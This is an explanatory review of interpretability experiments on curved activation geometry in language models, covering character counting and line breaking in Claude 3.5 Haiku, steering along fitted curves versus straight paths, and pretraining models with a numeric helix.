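Removing a feature's subspace shows whether the model's output depends on anything in it. Replacing the average activation for one value of the feature with the average for another shows whether the subspace holds the value itself. A stronger test is to move an activation along the curve and compare the outputs with those from a straight path between the same two points. Tracing the weights that act on the curve is the most informative approach, because it can show what the model does with the curve.

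### Removing and replacing the character count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* applies three of these tests to line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku correctly predicts a line break.

The researchers removed the count from one early layer by zeroing the activations along the leading principal components of the average activations for each count. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing the count had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. General damage to the activations would have harmed other predictions too.

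Removing a subspace can still give misleading results, because the subspace may also contain other features. The researchers consider this less of a problem here because the count is active on nearly every token, which makes it harder for other features to share its directions.

To replace the count, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count c:

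x → x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, keeping the earlier token's count six below the later one's. Changing c changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they replaced only the part within the six dimensions that contain the count curve. Those six dimensions therefore hold enough of the count to control the decision. But the replacement would also work if every count had its own unrelated direction, so this result is not evidence that the curve matters.

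*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) tests whether models represent numbers on a helix, a set of circles with different periods plus a straight line. Interventions based on a fitted helix affected the answers on five tasks other than adding two numbers. But a PCA baseline, which assumes no particular shape, had more effect on three of the five (integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0). An intervention can therefore work because it targets the right subspace, even if the proposed curve describes only part of what is there.

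### Along the curve or straight across

If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Ordinary inputs may rarely put the weekday part of an activation there. If so, training does little to make later layers respond sensibly to it.

If a layer used only the angle, the closest match along this path would still go through the days in order, but Tuesday and Wednesday would each be the closest match for only 14% of the path, and by a small margin.

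Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two kinds of path in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of values, they moved the last token's activation through 50 points, once along their fitted curve and once in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. At each point they compared the output probabilities p with the nearest distribution q on the curve of normal outputs, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

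−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. The first two columns of numbers below give the cumulative distance over the whole path. On average, it was 2.8 times as large for straight lines.

| Concept | Distance from normal outputs, along the curve | Distance from normal outputs, straight line | Match between optimised path and curve (R²) | Match between straight line and curve (R²) |
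| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The last two columns come from the reverse experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, though only moderately well for ages. They limited the search to the 32 leading principal components of normal activations, which may have made it easier to find a path that resembled the curve.

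The same approach works for a surface that a model can only have learned from its prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk on the grid. They fitted a surface to the average activations for the 25 positions. Steering along one coordinate of the surface moved the model's predictions steadily across the grid while the other coordinate hardly changed, whereas steering in a straight line made the predictions jump.

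### A wider spread and a jumping car

A straight path can also change a property the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, the small language model Llama 3.2 1B reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one have roughly the right mean and spread. The researchers steered activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, aiming for a predicted mean of 500. The straight path produced predictions with a mean of 500 but a much larger spread. On a spline through the average activations for intermediate means, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

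The spread at the midpoint depends on how the rest of the network processes the midpoint as well as on where it lies, so it need not be larger. Suppose the two distributions have means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100. Averaging their probabilities gives a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead, then exponentiating and rescaling the result to sum to one, gives a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

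The researchers also steered with the weights of their classifiers for each mean. Steering along a single direction between two classifiers changed the spread, as the straight path had. Moving smoothly through the family of classifiers preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small network that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls in a valley. The network's activations for different car positions form a curve. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hills. Steering along straight paths garbled the predicted image in places, and some paths ran into the activation for an unrelated position, which made the car jump there.

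Wurgaft and colleagues found that the curve folds back on itself. The activations for the car at the left wall and at the goal are close together, although these positions are at opposite ends of the track. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along an output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances.

The 0.99 is weak evidence because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from how close each activation was to the average for each position, so both curves came from the same activations. The predicted images are better evidence because the network's own decoder produced them.

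### Release years

Modell steered Llama 2-7b's answers about when songs, films and books came out. The experiment used 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and a three-dimensional curve that the Manifold Probe fitted at each layer. For each target year z from 1950 on, Modell added 100φ(z) to the activation at the last token of the title. Modell scored each intervention by the extent to which the model gave a year within two years of the target.

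Success peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. It dropped sharply after layer 15 and fell to the baseline by layer 20. Success also varied considerably with the target year. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

Modell did not compare this method with straight-line steering. The experiment also does not keep activations on the curve. It leaves the original year's contribution in place and adds a vector about 100 times as long as a year's normal contribution, if the probe estimates the curve's size correctly. The results therefore suggest that the directions from the curve's centre to its points encode years, but they are weaker evidence that the model needs activations to stay on the curve.

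### Why successful steering does not show that curvature matters

Steering experiments show that the model is sensitive to where its activations lie, but not that it would compute worse if those activations lay along a straight line instead of a curve. Later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce, so pushing activations away from their usual positions can cause errors whatever the reason for their shape. A model that stored the weekdays along a straight line might also make errors when its activations were pushed off the line.

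The comparison with a single straight line also favours the curve, because the curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate value. Moving along it from Monday to Thursday therefore includes replacing the activation with the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. A chain of straight segments between neighbouring averages would be a fairer alternative. For seven days evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, this chain is never more than 0.10 from the circle, so it would probably steer the model about as well as the curve does.

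When Bhalla and colleagues interpolated between the average activations for weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly. But an arc and a straight line between such close neighbours are almost the same.

Steering that follows the data does not require a smooth manifold. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) steers along shortest paths under a learned measure of distance, but does not claim that a true smooth manifold exists. The paper describes its data as finite and clustered, with a few hundred facts per task and about 21 paraphrases of each fact.

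Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that in their language tasks the answer is the concept itself, and they leave interventions on intermediate quantities to future work. Haiku's character count is an intermediate quantity, because the model uses it to choose between a word and a line break but never outputs it.

### Heads that rotate one count curve onto another

An attention head decides how much to take from an earlier token by comparing two vectors. It multiplies the current token's activation x by one matrix, W_Q, and the earlier token's activation y by another, W_K. The dot product of the results is the attention score:

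score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

At each token, x contains the number of characters on the current line. If the earlier token is a line break, y contains the width of the line it ended. The researchers trained separate probes for 150 character counts and 150 line widths, multiplied the probes' directions by a head's matrices, and compared the results. They used a random head from the same layer as a control.

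In the heads called boundary heads, the matrices rotate the two curves so that a character count of i lines up with a line width of i + ε, for a small offset ε, so the score is highest when the line is nearly full. With an offset of 5, for example, the score would peak at 45 characters on a 50-character line and at 95 on a 100-character line. The same head works for many line widths because the rotation shifts the whole curve at once.

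This is the clearest case of a model needing more than one dimension to represent a quantity, because there would be no such peak if the count and the width each lay along a single direction. A drawback of the bends is that ringing in the curves also creates weaker peaks at the wrong distances. Attention suppresses these because it converts scores into weights with an exponential function, which gives the highest score a disproportionate share of the weight.

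A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely, because it responds similarly on both sides of its peak. For example, one of Haiku's heads produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three with different offsets, which resolves the ambiguity. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values.

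Removing this second curve's two-dimensional subspace again had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for one number of remaining characters with the average for another changed Haiku's prediction of a line break before "aluminum".

### How the heads build the count

Attention heads also produce the count. Each counting head in the first layer (layer 0) attends to the preceding line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to a rough estimate of the number of tokens on the line multiplied by about four characters per token, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

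Different heads switch at different points in the line. In layer 0, each head's output lies nearly along a ray, and only the sum of their outputs forms a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97.

The researchers used these heads to disrupt the count by editing the text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in a common format for listing code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the line length, drew these heads' attention away and disrupted the model's line-break prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 before the edit.

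The researchers then tried 180 different two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and an insertion's effect correlated with how much it distracted the counting heads. This test avoids the main weakness of steering, since the network computes all its activations from text as usual, but it tests the heads that count, not the rotation that compares the count with the width. A more direct test would be to change the rotation in the boundary heads and check whether Haiku's line breaks move by the expected number of characters.

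### Will the next word fit?

To finish the task, Haiku has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. The researchers averaged activations about 90% of the way through the network for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The averages for the two quantities form curves that bend only moderately and lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

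In a simplified version, an activation with r characters remaining and a next token of length l is

x = r·a + l·b

where a and b are perpendicular directions of length one. The weighted sum (b − a)·x equals l − r, which is positive exactly when the token doesn't fit. A flat boundary therefore separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't. If both quantities used the same direction, a line with 3 characters left and a 9-character word would give the same activation as a line with 9 left and a 3-character word.

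Any two different directions would make the decision linearly separable, but perpendicular ones keep noise in one quantity from affecting the other. This step therefore needs two dimensions but no curvature.

A boundary from the averages predicted line breaks in real text with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen line break scores higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku does not always predict the next word correctly.

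The AUC measures what can be read from the activations, so it doesn't by itself show that Haiku uses this boundary. The researchers also traced how learned features contributed to one another in the aluminum example. A late feature that promotes the line break received its largest inputs from a feature for the approaching boundary and one for the word "aluminum", which is consistent with the geometric account.

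However, the researchers did not work out how Haiku infers the width from several earlier lines or how it handles words that span several tokens.

### Training a model with a helix

Interventions on a trained model can't show whether a different shape would have worked as well. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) instead imposed a shape during training and measured whether models learned faster. Their target shape for the numbers 0 to 999 is a helix, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 and a coordinate that grows steadily with the number.

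They added a penalty to the usual training loss,

1 − ⟨K_H, K_F⟩ / ( ‖K_H‖ ‖K_F‖ )

where K_H is the table of dot products between the model's activations for the numbers, after subtracting their mean, and K_F is the same table for the helix. The angle brackets multiply matching entries of the two tables and add up the results. The penalty is zero when the activations have the shape of the helix with every number in its place, regardless of the helix's position, orientation or overall size.

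The smallest models had 53 million parameters and trained on 300 million tokens, of which 2% were addition problems. Hong and colleagues applied the penalty between 5% and 40% of the way through training. The penalty raised accuracy on new problems, averaged over all of training, from 18.4% to 69.9%. The helix helped in all eight pairs of runs, and also in larger models of up to 1.07 billion parameters.

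To check that the right geometry was responsible, they shuffled which number went with which point on the helix. At one fixed learning rate, the shuffled helix lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, while the correct one raised it by 62.0 points.

To separate the effect of the shape from that of the information it makes readable, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, on two-digit addition. In one condition, they required only that a number's remainder after division by each of the helix's periods be linearly readable. This gave 25% to 42% of the helix's benefit, so the full geometry helped beyond making the remainders readable, at least under these training conditions.

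The benefit also depended on the operation. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, at checkpoints where it was still learning them. The helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points but lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12. Adding a fixed number shifts every point along the helix in the same way, but multiplication has no such simple form.

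These results show that a helix can help a model learn addition, but they don't show that ordinary models need one. Each number was a single token, so the models had to learn that 47 consists of four tens and seven units. Splitting numbers into digits sped up learning by about as much as the best use of the helix, and adding the helix to the split numbers helped little.

When arithmetic made up 7% of the training data, one circle per digit worked nearly as well as the helix, averaging 84.9% accuracy compared with 88.2%. More training also narrowed the gap between models with and without the helix. With four times as many tokens, average accuracy was 85.1% with the helix and 68.7% without it, and every model without it eventually reached 90%.

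Hong and colleagues also intervened on OLMo 2 models after training. When they replaced a number's helix coordinates with those of a wrong number, accuracy collapsed wherever the model could otherwise add, so these models do read numbers from the helix's subspace. But moving the activations onto a perfect helix never improved the models' answers, so a model may depend on the coordinates without benefiting from a more regular shape.

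It is also unclear how far the benefit extends beyond arithmetic. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned models with imposed shapes for 36 kinds of concept, such as circles for cycles, lines for ordered values and trees for categories. Among the shapes that did not already encode the answers, only those for numbers and months gave robust gains. The shapes were rough and made by hand, so better ones might help with other concepts.
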